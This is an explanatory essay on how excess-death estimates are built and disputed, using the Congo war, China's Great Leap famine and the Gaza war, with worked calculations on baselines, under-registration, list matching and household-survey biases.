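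Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Spagat reports the project's 95 percent intervals for the six years as 1.3 to 4.5 million with the IRC's baseline and −550,000 to 2.4 million with a baseline of 2.0. Each interval is calculated as if its baseline were certain, so neither reflects uncertainty about the baseline, which is the main source of disagreement.

The choice of baseline also mattered outside the journals. The IRC calculated 38,000 excess deaths a month from its 2004 survey, but a baseline of 2.0 gives about 6,400. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo* describes the IRC's figure as a probable factor in a 45 percent rise in aid between 2004 and 2005. The case for aid did not really depend on the baseline, though, because people were dying of treatable diseases at the same rate whether or not the war was the cause.

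### Which baseline?

Coghlan and colleagues had defended their choice of baseline as cautious before the critique appeared, because UNICEF's estimate for Congo before the war was only 1.2 and two other sources gave 1.25 for 1998. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) agrees with the IRC on this point and adds that the 1984 census gave 1.3.

These pre-war figures are weak evidence, as Coghlan and colleagues partly concede, because Congo had no death registration to base them on. Even the census figure is disputed. Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, put the 1984 rate close to 1.6 and think it probably rose afterwards as the economy collapsed. Official rates can also be far too low. Gang, O'Keeffe and Roberts (2023), in *Cross-sectional survey in Central African Republic finds mortality 4-times higher*,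 found that mortality in that country, which borders Congo, was four times the United Nations figure. That result makes the IRC's high wartime rates more believable, but it also makes it harder to trust the low official rate that the IRC relied on to call its baseline cautious.

The critics' figure of 2.0 also has problems. It comes from the 2002 survey, whose "west" included territory that rebels still controlled at the end of 2001. Congo Research Group argues that the war harmed the rest of the west as well. To the extent that it did, a western baseline already includes some of the war deaths it is used to measure. The estimate's interval, 1.5 to 2.6, is also wide enough to include the IRC's baseline. Two years later the IRC measured 1.8 in the same area.

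The table applies each candidate to 60 million people over six years, with the measured rate held at 2.2.

| Baseline (deaths per 1,000 per month) | Where it comes from | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's pre-war estimate for Congo | 4.3 million |
| 1.3 | 1984 census, according to Congo Research Group | 3.9 million |
| 1.5 | Sub-Saharan average, used by the IRC | 3.0 million |
| 1.6 | 1984 census, according to Kapend and colleagues | 2.6 million |
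| 1.8 | Western Congo, 2003–04 | 1.7 million |
| 2.0 | Western Congo, 2002, used by the critics | 0.9 million |

Comparing regions avoids the borrowed average. In 2003–04 the mortality rate was 2.9 in the five eastern provinces and 1.8 in the west. By 2006–07 the gap had narrowed as violence in the east declined, with rates of 2.6 and 2.0. This is good evidence that the war killed many people through disease, but it can't give a total death toll, because nobody knows whether mortality in the east was already higher before 1998.

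### Did child mortality rise?

The project also made a wider claim, that national death rates usually fall during wars. *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based*, by the project's director, Mack (2010), reports that under-five mortality rose in only 5 percent of the 480 country-years of major war between 1970 and 2008. The epidemiologist Les Roberts, who led the IRC's first surveys and co-authored the *Lancet* survey of Iraq, rejected the claim. In *Human Security Report*, a critique on the African Arguments website, he complained that the claim contradicted an earlier report by the same project, which had said that war-related disease kills far more people than weapons do. He also objected that the project studied whole countries instead of the populations caught up in the fighting. Mack replied that national rates were the subject of the study, and agreed that rates inside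 war zones are often many times higher.

The main independent evidence for Congo is the 2007 Demographic and Health Survey, part of an international series that uses a standard method. African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), which sets out the project's answer to Roberts, notes that this survey showed child mortality declining slowly over the period in which the IRC's early surveys showed it rising. The surveys also found different levels of child mortality. The IRC's last survey found 5.0 deaths per 1,000 young children per month, a rate at which about a quarter of children would die before age five. According to Spagat, the demographic survey gave about half the IRC's rate.

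On this evidence, child mortality in Congo as a whole probably did not rise during the war. It could still have risen in the east, since a national average can fall while one region gets worse. Demographic surveys also rely on mothers' reports about their children, so they miss children whose mothers have died.

The discrepancy affects the whole toll, because young children account for nearly half of the deaths. If the IRC counted twice as many child deaths as occurred but counted other deaths correctly, the national rate would fall from 2.2 to about 1.7. The excess over a baseline of 1.5 would be as small as the critics' figure. But the critics' baseline also came from an IRC survey, so it would have to come down too.

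### Rates that were already moving

Suppose a country's death rate would have fallen from 2.0 to 1.7 per 1,000 people per month in peacetime, but falls only to 1.9 during a war. In a population of 60 million, the war is then causing 144,000 extra deaths a year by the end of the period, even though the death rate has fallen. Mack's finding is therefore compatible with a large toll. The size of the toll depends on how fast the rate would have fallen without the war, which nobody can observe.

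Using a regional average as the baseline causes a different problem when a country's death rate has long been high, because the method keeps counting excess deaths after the war is over. The Human Security Report Project imagined Congo's rate averaging 2.0 over the ten years after the surveys. The IRC's method would add 5.8 million deaths for that period, but a baseline of 2.0 would add none. The regional average can also change for reasons unrelated to Congo. When it fell from 1.5 to 1.4, the IRC lowered its baseline, which alone added about 96,000 deaths to the last survey's toll (59.9 million × 0.0001 × 16).

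Death rates in Congo had probably been rising for two decades before the war. *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts* (Lambert and Lohlé-Tart 2008) estimates that life expectancy fell from 52 years in 1977 to 46.7 in 1984 and 42.6 in 1998. It then calculates how many deaths Congo would have avoided if mortality had stopped getting worse in a given year. Stopping the rise in 1977 would have avoided 6.1 million deaths by 2005, and stopping it in 1984 would have avoided 2.4 million. Stopping it in 1992 would have avoided only about 400,000 by the end of 2004. The paper assigns roughly half of those to the conflict areas and puts the war's toll at 200,000. It attributes most of the millions of deaths to Mobutu's misrule.

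Their figure is probably too low. They built their death rates from United Nations estimates for a few widely spaced years, which can hardly reflect a sudden wartime rise. The resulting population closely matched the voter rolls of 2005–06, but small children who died in the war would have been too young to vote even if they had lived. The check is therefore almost no evidence about the age group with the most deaths. Kapend and colleagues could not repeat the analysis because they could not get the voter data.

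The study by Kapend, Hinde and Bijak uses the 1984 census and household surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2007. It compares a population that follows the rates in those surveys with one whose rates move in a straight line from 1984 to 2007, and finds between 1.0 and 1.9 million excess deaths for 1998–2007. *The D R Congo conflict (1998-2004)*, an earlier version by the same team, estimated a population loss of 2.4 million, or 1.7 million after allowing for migration. The straight line is also a guess. If the war was still raising death rates in 2007, the baseline is too high and the toll too low, while the hardship of the early 1990s, which the 1995 survey picked up, raises the estimate.

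New surveys cannot now recover Congo's 1997 death rate with any precision, so the baseline for estimating excess deaths remains uncertain. Demographers face the same difficulty with China's famine. A death registry like the one Puerto Rico had before Hurricane Maria reduces the uncertainty, but Congo had none. Even so, one to two million is the most defensible range for the whole period, and 5.4 million is very probably too high.

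## China's famine, 1958–1962: deaths reconstructed from incomplete registers

The famine in China between 1958 and 1962 was the largest in recorded history, and estimates of its death toll range from under 4 million to 45 million. The main dispute in the Congo was over the baseline, but in China the total number of deaths is also uncertain, because local officials failed to register about a third of them and the government kept the national totals secret until the early 1980s.

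The famine grew out of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize the country within a few years by organizing peasants into huge communes. Peng (1987), in *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*, describes how planners cut the area sown with grain and sent farm workers to make iron in backyard furnaces. By 1960 grain output was 26 percent below its earlier level, yet the state had taken nearly 40 percent of the 1959 harvest, up from about 25 percent before the campaign. Most victims seem to have starved outright, whereas in other famines, as Ó Gráda (2011) points out in *Great Leap into Famine*, disease has killed most of the victims.

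### Fifteen million from the official rates

Local offices were supposed to record every birth, death and move in household registers. The statistics bureau published yearly totals from these registers in 1983, and these totals are enough for a first estimate. The table's death rates come from *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine* (Zhao and Reimondos, 2012), and its populations come from *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)* (Sun, 2016). The baseline is the official 1957 rate of 10.8 deaths per 1,000 people.

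| Year | Average population (millions) | Official death rate (per 1,000) | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 653 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 1959 | 666 | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 667 | 25.4 | 9.7 |
| 1961 | 660 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The excess comes to about 15 million, nearly two-thirds of it in 1960. It includes only deaths that somebody registered.

### Deaths that nobody registered

Demographers could check the register against independent sources. China held censuses in 1953, 1964 and 1982. A fertility survey in 1982 also covered about one person in a thousand, and more than 310,000 women aged 15 to 67 listed the children they had borne. *Rapid Population Change in China, 1952-1982* (Coale, 1984) used the survey to estimate birth rates for past years, multiplied them by the number of women alive in each year, and compared the results with the registered births.

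Once the births are known, the deaths follow from simple bookkeeping. Very few people entered or left China, so the population at the end of a period equals the population at the start, plus births, minus deaths. Sun's figures make it possible to try this for 1954 to 1964. The population grew by 117 million, from 588 to 705 million. Officials registered 226 million births and 94.5 million deaths, which would have meant growth of about 132 million, so the register is already nearly 15 million people out. Suppose officials also missed 15 percent of births. Then mothers had 266 million babies, and the number of deaths must have been:

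266 million − 117 million = 149 million

On that assumption, officials registered only 63 percent of deaths. Peng cites three published estimates for 1958–62, which put the share of deaths registered at 61 to 64 percent and the share of births at 84 to 85 percent. The estimates agree closely, but all three demographers used much the same data. The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of births registered. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, reports Coale's finding that the register omitted a fifth of births between the first two censuses. With that figure, the same calculation implies that officials registered only 57 percent of deaths.

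The censuses show roughly how many people died between 1953 and 1964, but not how many of them died in the famine. Researchers therefore have to judge how complete the register was in ordinary years as well as in the famine. The next table assumes that officials registered 64 percent of deaths in 1958–61 and varies the share they registered before 1958.

| Share of deaths registered before the famine | Corrected baseline (per 1,000) | Excess deaths, 1958–61 |
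|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10.8 | 40 million |
| 84 percent | 12.9 | 34 million |
| 70 percent | 15.4 | 28 million |
| 64 percent | 16.9 | 24 million |

The toll in the top row is too high because it corrects the famine deaths but not the baseline. The 84 percent figure comes from a 1957 sample survey of 52 million people that Sun cites, though its interviewers may have missed deaths too. Registration probably did get worse in the famine, when communes were in chaos and whole families died, but nobody measured by how much.

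### Births that never happened

China's official population fell by 13.5 million in 1960 and 1961, partly because far fewer babies were born. Comparing the actual population with the one China would have had without the famine therefore counts missing births along with deaths. The Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* projects a population of 711 million from earlier growth, compared with an actual 659 million. It attributes the gap of 52 million to 36 million deaths and 16 million missing births.

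The split between deaths and lost births is very uncertain. Peng puts the births lost or postponed in 1958–62 at about 25 million, and Zhao and Reimondos cite estimates from 15 to 30 million. Subtracting 25 million from the gap, instead of 16 million, would leave 27 million deaths. The trend line adds further error because the Cato Institute fitted it to unreliable official totals.

By Peng's figures, women had about 5.6 children by age 39 before the campaign. At 1961 birth rates they would have had 3.06, and at 1963 rates they would have had 6.9. Births fell because hungry women conceived less easily, couples lived apart while one of them looked for work, and some people put off marrying. Some of the lost births were only delayed, but the 1963 boom made up for only part of the loss.

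Missing births also affect the estimate of famine deaths. Infants die at much higher rates than most other people, so a year with few births should have fewer deaths than the usual crude death rate implies. In the six badly affected provinces that Zhao and Reimondos studied, nearly 120 of every 1,000 infants died in 1957. At that rate, 25 million fewer births would mean about 3 million fewer expected deaths. A fixed baseline could therefore understate the famine toll by a similar amount.

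### One point on the baseline

Peng used the average official death rate for 1956 and 1957, 11.1 per 1,000, as his baseline. He avoided the years after the famine because a famine kills the frailest people first, which leaves the death rate unusually low for a while. China's death rate had been falling quickly before 1958, so a fixed baseline may understate the toll.

Each extra point on the baseline removes the same number of deaths. With an average population of 662 million over the four years 1958 to 1961, one more death per 1,000 people per year gives:

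662,000,000 × 0.001 × 4 ≈ 2.6 million

That is about a tenth of a toll of 27 million, whereas in the Congo raising the baseline by half a point a month removed two-thirds of the excess deaths. The baseline matters less in China because the death rate rose so far above it. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 41 million deaths, and the three-point difference between their baselines accounts for only about 8 million of those.

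### From 23 to 32.5 million

Peng estimated 23 million excess deaths from provincial records. He had death rates and populations for 14 provinces, which held 61 percent of China's people, and calculated 14.2 million excess registered deaths there. Dividing by 0.61 to cover the whole country gives 23.3 million. Peng also assumed that under-registration was about 10 percent worse during the crisis, but his published total can include almost none of that adjustment.

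The 14 provinces had about as many excess deaths as the official national rates imply for the whole country, so the provincial and national figures cannot both be right. This discrepancy accounts for most of the difference between the estimates of 15 and 23 million. Scaling up from the 14 provinces is uncertain because more than half of their 14.2 million excess deaths were in Sichuan. The 14 also leave out Anhui, where Peng believed the death toll was about as bad, and several provinces that suffered much less. Peng called the national estimate very rough.

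*Famine in China, 1958-61* (Ashton, Hill and colleagues, 1984) estimated almost 30 million premature deaths. Garnaut lists three other studies that used much the same data and found 27 or 28 million. These totals are higher than Peng's mainly because the demographers used the censuses and the survey to correct for unregistered deaths. They also counted over slightly different periods, from four to six years.

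The historian Cao Shuji estimated the toll at 32.5 million using gazetteers, the official local histories that counties and cities publish. These probably omit deaths too. In Cao's data for Anhui, according to Ó Gráda, the death rate rose by 260 percent in the towns and almost eightfold in the countryside. Cao's total is only about 3 million higher than that of Ashton and colleagues, roughly the effect of changing the baseline death rate by one point, so the difference means little.

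### Forty-five million

In *Mao's Great Famine*, the historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 45 million people died. According to Ó Gráda, Dikötter started with Cao's figure of 32.5 million and raised it because reports in Communist Party archives gave more deaths than the gazetteers did for the same places. Ó Gráda calls this a 50 percent increase, but 45 million is 38 percent more than 32.5 million.

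The archives do not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so estimates of the famine toll depend on the baseline death rate. Dikötter used 10 per 1,000, which is below the official rate for 1957, and that rate was already too low because some deaths went unregistered. Ó Gráda thinks the true rate just after the 1949 revolution was about 25 and doubts the government could have cut it to 10 in under a decade. Doing so would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dikötter's account. Raising the baseline from 10 to 15 would reduce the estimated toll over four years by about 13 million.

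Yang Songlin (2021), in *Telling the Truth*, objects that Dikötter generalized from fewer than 20 counties and relied on inside information that nobody can confirm. He is a retired official with his own position to defend, since he argues for a toll of 4 million at most. But his point about the counties is fair, especially if investigators wrote most about the places with the most deaths.

Dikötter's estimate of 45 million deaths is probably too high. His archives give good reason to think that the gazetteers miss deaths, and Ó Gráda finds his evidence of killings by local officials compelling. But the archives do not justify adding more than 12 million deaths nationwide, and he had none from Anhui or Henan, two of the worst-hit provinces. His defenders stress the quality of the documents. A review in The New York Review of Books describes reports by teams that Beijing sent to investigate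 the villages, which are better evidence than the figures local officials chose to send up. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* calls 45 million as plausible as the journalist Yang Jisheng's estimate of about 35 million.

### Under four million

Sun Jingxian, a mathematician, argues that most of the missing people were alive. Between 1956 and 1959 about 30 million villagers registered in cities, but only 18 million of them left their village registers, so officials counted nearly 12 million people twice. The government then sent workers back to the countryside. In 1961–63 about 23 million people gave up their city registration, but fewer than 10 million of them registered in a village. In Sun's view, the registered population shrank because officials cancelled duplicates and lost track of people who had gone home.

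Garnaut accepts that this is a logically possible explanation for the mismatch between the official population totals and the registered births and deaths. But it does not explain away the excess in registered deaths. Officials recorded 36 million deaths in 1959–61, about 14.5 million more than expected at the 1957 death rate, and Sun needs two further steps to reduce that excess to 3.66 million. He first raises the baseline death rate to about 13 per 1,000, because the register had missed deaths before the famine, which lowers the excess to about 10.4 million. He then subtracts 6.75 million deaths, assuming that these people had died before 1959 and that officials only recorded their deaths during the famine years.

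The higher baseline is reasonable. Late entries probably occurred too, because the government was tightening registration and some provinces' figures look odd. Anhui's official death rate, for example, rose from 16.7 per 1,000 in 1959 to 68.6 in 1960, then fell to 8.1 in 1961. But Sun gives no count of late entries, and many of them would have been famine deaths from the year before. He also makes no allowance for unregistered famine deaths, so his estimate requires the register to have become complete during the worst years of the crisis. If officials registered only 64 percent of famine deaths, a baseline close to Sun's gives a toll of about 34 million.

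Sun's argument also holds only if the 1964 census missed nearly 15 million living people. Yang Jisheng asked what they had eaten, since food depended on registration. Sun replied that this was true in cities but that villages fed anyone who worked in the fields. His answer is reasonable for many returning workers.

Mothers' reports are much harder to reconcile with a toll under 4 million. A second fertility survey, in 1988, recorded when children had died. Zhao and Reimondos found that infant mortality in the six provinces rose from just under 120 per 1,000 in 1957 to 228 in 1960. The share of children who would live to age ten fell from 76 percent at 1957 death rates to 59 percent at 1959 rates. The World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* also reports that infant mortality nearly doubled nationwide. Errors in household registration cannot explain these deaths, because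 the women were describing their own children.

Political support helped spread the low estimates. Garnaut reports that Party journals promoted Sun's work from August 2013, during a campaign against critical histories of the Party, while Yang Jisheng's book on the famine remained banned in mainland China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities* reports that Sun was then claiming at most 2.5 million deaths. His result is doubtful because it depends on assumptions that the surveys contradict, not because it had official backing.

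The best-supported range is therefore about 24 to 33 million deaths. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many deaths officials missed before and during the famine.

### What pressure and delay did to the records

Officials had reasons to falsify the figures during the famine. Provinces reported grain harvests totaling 2.5 times the real harvest. Garnaut writes that the yearly population totals seem to have started from the economic plan, which assumed growth of 2 to 3 percent, and that officials commonly altered the totals to fit it. Local units also padded their rolls to get more grain. Sun cites a 1959 count in Shandong which found that the rolls overstated the population by 1.52 million, nearly 3 percent of the province. Leaving the dead on the register would also have brought in extra grain.

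These pressures distorted the numbers in different directions at different times, so no single correction factor can correct the errors. Sun is right that when the government later removed false entries, the population appeared to fall faster than people were dying. Researchers can't distinguish cancelled entries from deaths using the yearly totals alone, which is why the censuses matter so much.

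In 1962 the Party said that bad weather had caused food shortages and some deaths in isolated districts. Outside scholars had no clear idea of the scale until Coale analyzed newly released figures in 1981, and he received the 1982 census and survey results only at the end of 1983, more than twenty years after the worst of the famine. But the new data were very good. Checks on the 1982 census found a net undercount of only 0.15 per 1,000 people, and Zhao and Reimondos consider the fertility surveys free of the deliberate concealment that distorted other records.

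But like the demographic survey in the Congo, these surveys miss children whose mothers had died, so the measured rise in child deaths is probably too small. The 1982 survey included women who had been as old as 45 in 1960, but it recorded only whether each child was still alive, not when any had died. The 1988 survey asked for dates of death, but its oldest respondents had been about 29 in 1960, so it left out older mothers.

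Mothers' memories may also have faded. Zhao and Reimondos compared the two surveys for children born in the same years, and the share who had lived to 1982 usually differed by less than 1 percent. For children born in 1961, the share was 4.7 percent higher in the later survey. Mothers may have stopped mentioning some of the children who died, but the two surveys also sampled different women, which could explain some of the difference.

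Neither survey asked about the deaths of old people. The evidence for those deaths comes mainly from the censuses. In 1964 China had fewer people over 65 than in 1953, and far fewer in the worst-hit provinces. Garnaut credits that observation to Yang Songlin, whose estimate of the death toll is among the lowest.

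## Gaza, 2023–2025: official lists, matched lists and a household survey

Researchers tested Gaza's official death count in two ways while the war was still going on, whereas demographers had waited more than twenty years for data that could test China's official figures on the famine. The war began on October 7, 2023, when fighters led by Hamas attacked Israel, killed more than 1,200 people and took over 250 hostages. Israel then bombed and invaded the Gaza Strip, where about 2.1 million people lived.

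By January 5, 2025, Gaza's Ministry of Health had counted 49,090 violent deaths, according to Middle East Eye. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2025) compared three lists of the dead and estimated 64,260 by June 30, 2024, half a year earlier. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2026) used a household survey and estimated 75,200 by January 5, 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The highest figure is about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with more than ten times for Iraq.

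The baseline hardly matters for violent deaths, because few of those killed would have died by violence in peacetime. The dispute is over how many deaths the Ministry missed or made up.

### The Ministry's count

The Ministry first counted deaths from hospital records. In October 2023 it began publishing lists of the dead with each person's name, age, sex and identity number, and it later added deaths that families reported through an online form. Its total also included people it could not name, so its list of June 30, 2024 has 28,185 names, while its total at that date was about 37,900.

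Israel has questioned the figures because Hamas controls the Ministry, though the United Nations has long considered them reliable. Ayyub (2026) reports in *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says* (Reuters) that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the figures were broadly accurate. The army later said that this did not reflect its official data. Other observers worried that the Ministry was missing deaths, since many hospitals had stopped working and thousands of bodies lay under collapsed buildings.

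### Matching lists

List matching estimates total deaths from two lists, such as hospital records and online forms filled in by families. It multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the number of names on both. This gives the right total only if the lists are independent and every name on them is real.

The table keeps the true toll at 100 and changes how the lists came about.

| How the lists came about | Hospital list | Form | On both | Estimate |
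|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families use the form whether or not the hospital recorded the death | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Many families skip the form once the hospital has recorded the death | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| The same well-connected families appear on both lists | 60 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| Someone adds 20 invented names to the hospital list | 80 | 50 | 30 | 133 |

The *Lancet* study used the Ministry's hospital records, the Ministry's online form and obituaries on social media. The first two lists came from the same office, and a family's dealings with the hospital could easily have affected whether it used the form. A third list allows a partial correction for this dependence. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* also made this correction, where two of the three lists had drawn on social media. The correction can't recover deaths that every list misses for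 the same reason. When a bomb kills a whole family, nobody may be left to fill in a form or write an obituary, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

Invented names would push it the other way, as the last row shows. JNS reports complaints that the study did not mention who runs the Ministry, and quotes Joel Zivot of Emory University, who called the work "classic data torturing." His remark is not evidence, but list matching can't test the charge of inflation, because an invented name looks just like a real death that the other lists missed. Testing the charge requires data from outside the Ministry.

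*Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* (Jamaluddine, Jaffal and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of the Ministry's list. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had records of 17,713 women who were pregnant when the war began. Nurses in the West Bank phoned most of them, obtained information on 10,928 and learned that 67 had died. The Ministry had listed 35 of the 67 (52 percent) and no other deaths among the 10,928.

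If the Ministry had named the same share of all the dead, its 28,185 names would imply about 54,000 deaths by the end of June 2024. Because this estimate rests on only 67 deaths, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 44,000 to 70,000. Some of the 32 unlisted women may also have died of bleeding or infection, which a list of war deaths would leave out. A separate UNRWA inquiry found 21 such deaths among pregnant refugees. If all 21 were among the 32, the Ministry had listed 35 of 46 war deaths, and its names would imply only 37,000 deaths, about the number it had already announced. The phone calls are therefore good evidence that the lists were incomplete and that the Ministry did not invent deaths in this group, but weak evidence of how many deaths the lists missed.

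### Two thousand households

Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead of the Ministry's records. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, run by the pollster Khalil Shikaki, did the fieldwork from December 30, 2024 to January 5, 2025. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Over 75,000 killed in 15 months* reports that interviewers visited 2,000 households with 9,729 members, and that 97.2 percent of the households they approached took part.

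The interviewers asked who belonged to the household before they asked about deaths. This order would have made it harder for a respondent to add a dead cousin who had lived elsewhere. The household roster also gave the team the number of people at risk, which it needed to calculate a death rate.

Each person in the sample represents about 216 residents of Gaza (2.1 million divided by 9,729), so a toll of 75,200 corresponds to roughly 350 killings reported in the survey. If those deaths were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percent either way. The published interval is wider, about 15 percent either way, which is expected because one explosion can kill several members of a family.

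The sampled households had 4.9 members on average, compared with about 5.5 in Gaza as a whole. The researchers used weights to correct for such differences between the sample and the known population. If the sample had too few children, for example, each child would count for more people. Weights can restore the right mix of ages, but they can't correct the estimate if the families interviewed had lost more or fewer members than similar families who weren't interviewed.

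Fighting kept interviewers out of some areas, so people who had fled those areas represented them in the sample. If the people who stayed behind were in more danger, the survey undercounts deaths there. It also misses families with no survivors. The phone survey of pregnant women gives some idea of how concentrated deaths can be among people interviewers can't reach. The Ministry's list included 0.3 percent of the women the nurses got through to and 2.2 percent of those who were unreachable or refused. Part of that difference arises simply because women who had died could not answer their phones, but a household survey has a milder version of the same problem.

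Respondents also reported missing relatives, which scales up to an estimated 12,200 missing people in the population. Some may have been in Israeli detention and others dead under rubble. The researchers counted none of them as dead. Counting all of them would raise the estimate of violent deaths to 87,400, just above the top of the survey's interval.

### One team with a quarter of the deaths

The main dispute over the survey is about two interviewing teams. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin reanalyzed the data that Spagat and colleagues had made public and criticized the survey in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet Global Health*. Zlochin also made the case in The Jewish Chronicle. A team labeled Gaza9 did about 8 percent of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the survey's violent deaths. Another team,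 Gaza3, found a death rate about twice that of the remaining teams.

Both teams also recorded unusually small households with few children. Gaza9's households averaged about 3.7 members, 28 percent of them children, and Gaza3's averaged 2.8 members, 19 percent of them children, whereas about half of Gaza's people are children. The teams may have left living children off the roster. That would inflate the death rate even if every reported death was real, because the same deaths would be divided among fewer people.

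Spagat and colleagues had themselves reported that leaving out the Gaza9 team would substantially reduce the estimated undercount. They found that three of the areas it covered were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and they have also suggested that violence was concentrated where the team worked. Zlochin replies that in one place Gaza9 found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. Priority shelters might explain that contrast, but only for the three areas that were in them.

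Leaving out both teams lowers the estimated toll by more than a fifth, to somewhat under 60,000. Zlochin stresses that the difference from the Ministry's count is then within the margin of error. But the best estimate is still about 10,000 above that count, so even the critics' version of the survey does not support the claim that the Ministry inflated the toll. Excluding the teams entirely probably also overcorrects, because the families in the priority shelters are part of Gaza's population and should be in the sample, though not in excessive numbers.

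AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* summarizes the letter's other objections. According to the GPS records, sampling areas overlapped and interviewers covered only small parts of them. Zlochin adds that interviewers often kept to main roads, a criticism also made of survey work in Iraq. Relatives who had separated during the war might also have reported the same death twice. This would raise the estimated death rate if each group listed only its own living members along with the same dead relatives, but would distort it much less if both listed the whole original household.

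Zlochin calls the result a convenience sample, drawn from whoever was easiest to reach. Such samples can also underestimate deaths. The medical charity MSF surveyed its staff and their families in Gaza and found 0.41 deaths per 10,000 people per day, less than half the rate implied by Spagat and colleagues' figures. MSF warns that its result cannot be extrapolated to the population.

Women, children and older people accounted for 56.2 percent of the violent deaths in the survey, roughly the same share as in the Ministry's records. Hamas has rarely disclosed how many of its fighters have died, so the number of combatants among the dead remains unknown.

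### When agreement is evidence

Two of the three approaches that UN Women's *Invisible No More* (2026) describes as independent rely on the same estimate of underreporting. The report says all three agree on an official undercount of about 35 to 42 percent. The approaches are the survey, the matched lists and a model by Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues, which uses the rate of underreporting from the list-matching study. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues estimated 78,318 violent deaths by the end of 2024 and described the closeness of this figure to the survey's as mutual validation. The Ministry had reported 45,541 deaths in Gaza by then, and dividing that by 0.59, the share of deaths recorded by the Ministry according to the list-matching study, gives about 77,000. The model's agreement with the survey therefore mostly repeats the agreement between the survey and the matched lists.

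| Estimate | Up to | Violent deaths | Ministry's count | Implied undercount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List matching | June 2024 | 64,260 | 37,900 | 41% |
| Household survey | January 2025 | 75,200 | 49,090 | 35% |
| Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues | December 2024 | 78,318 | 45,541 | 42% |
| Acosta and colleagues | October 2025 | 115,000 | 67,160 | 42% |

The last row is the newest of these estimates. *War, So Much War… Death, How Much Death* (Acosta, Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) extends the same model to two years of war and estimates more than 115,000 direct deaths, with a range from 104,000 to 129,000. It assumes that the Ministry continued to miss 40 percent of deaths. UN Women made a similar assumption when it multiplied the Ministry's December 2025 count by 1.69 to estimate that more than 38,000 women and girls had died. Nobody has measured the undercount since January 2025. The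 Ministry has been adding deaths reported by families, so it may have narrowed the gap. If it was missing only a quarter of deaths by October 2025, the toll would be about 90,000.

The survey and the matched lists share no data, so their agreement supports both estimates. Applying the 41 percent undercount from the matched lists to the Ministry's count for January 2025 gives about 83,000 deaths, which is inside the survey's interval. The list-matching estimate could be too high because of how families used the online form, and the survey estimate could be too high because of two unusual survey teams. It would be a coincidence if these unrelated faults had produced errors of similar size. The fault they share is that they miss families with no survivors, which makes both estimates too low.

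If the critics are right about the two teams, the survey estimate would be under 60,000 and would no longer match the 83,000. A range of about 60,000 to 85,000 violent deaths by early January 2025 allows for both possibilities, and the Ministry's figure of 49,090 would be too low even at the bottom of that range.

### Deaths from illness and hunger

The survey also found an estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. Many of these people would have died in peacetime, and the researchers put the expected number for the period at 7,716. The excess is:

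16,300 − 7,716 ≈ 8,600

The published excess is about 8,500, which differs slightly from a calculation using 16,300 because that total is rounded. The baseline is just under 3 deaths per 1,000 people per year, which is very low because Gaza's population is so young. An error of 0.5 deaths per 1,000 in that rate would change the excess by about 1,300. Sampling error matters more, because the 16,300 is extrapolated from only about 75 deaths reported in the survey. That alone could put the excess anywhere from about 5,000 to 12,000.

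The survey found far fewer indirect deaths than some researchers had projected. In July 2024, a letter by Khatib and colleagues in *The Lancet* assumed four indirect deaths for every direct one and used the Ministry's count of about 37,000 to estimate a toll above 186,000. At that ratio, the survey's 75,200 violent deaths by January 2025 would have come with about 300,000 indirect deaths. The survey found about one indirect death for every nine violent ones.

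The comparison isn't entirely fair because the letter included deaths expected in later months and years. Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry Estimate—by a Lot* also points out that the survey ended before the worst part of the humanitarian crisis, including a period of famine. Acosta and colleagues therefore treat the survey's ratio of roughly 10 percent as a lower limit. The 8,500 is a reasonable estimate for the first fifteen months but should not be extrapolated to later ones. Still, reaching four to one for the people killed by January 2025 would take some 290,000 further deaths, about one in seven of Gaza's people.

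A multiplier for indirect deaths taken from other wars fails when the new war differs from them. The International Rescue Committee's 2001 figures for eastern Congo imply about six nonviolent war deaths for every violent one, but violence there was spread over a huge area where people already died young of malaria and diarrhea. Gaza had low mortality and a working health system before the war, and some care continued. Among refugee women whose births are on record, 97.4 percent delivered in a health facility, compared with 99.4 percent of women before the war. The bombing also killed so many people directly that the ratio of indirect to direct deaths would be low even if many people died indirectly.

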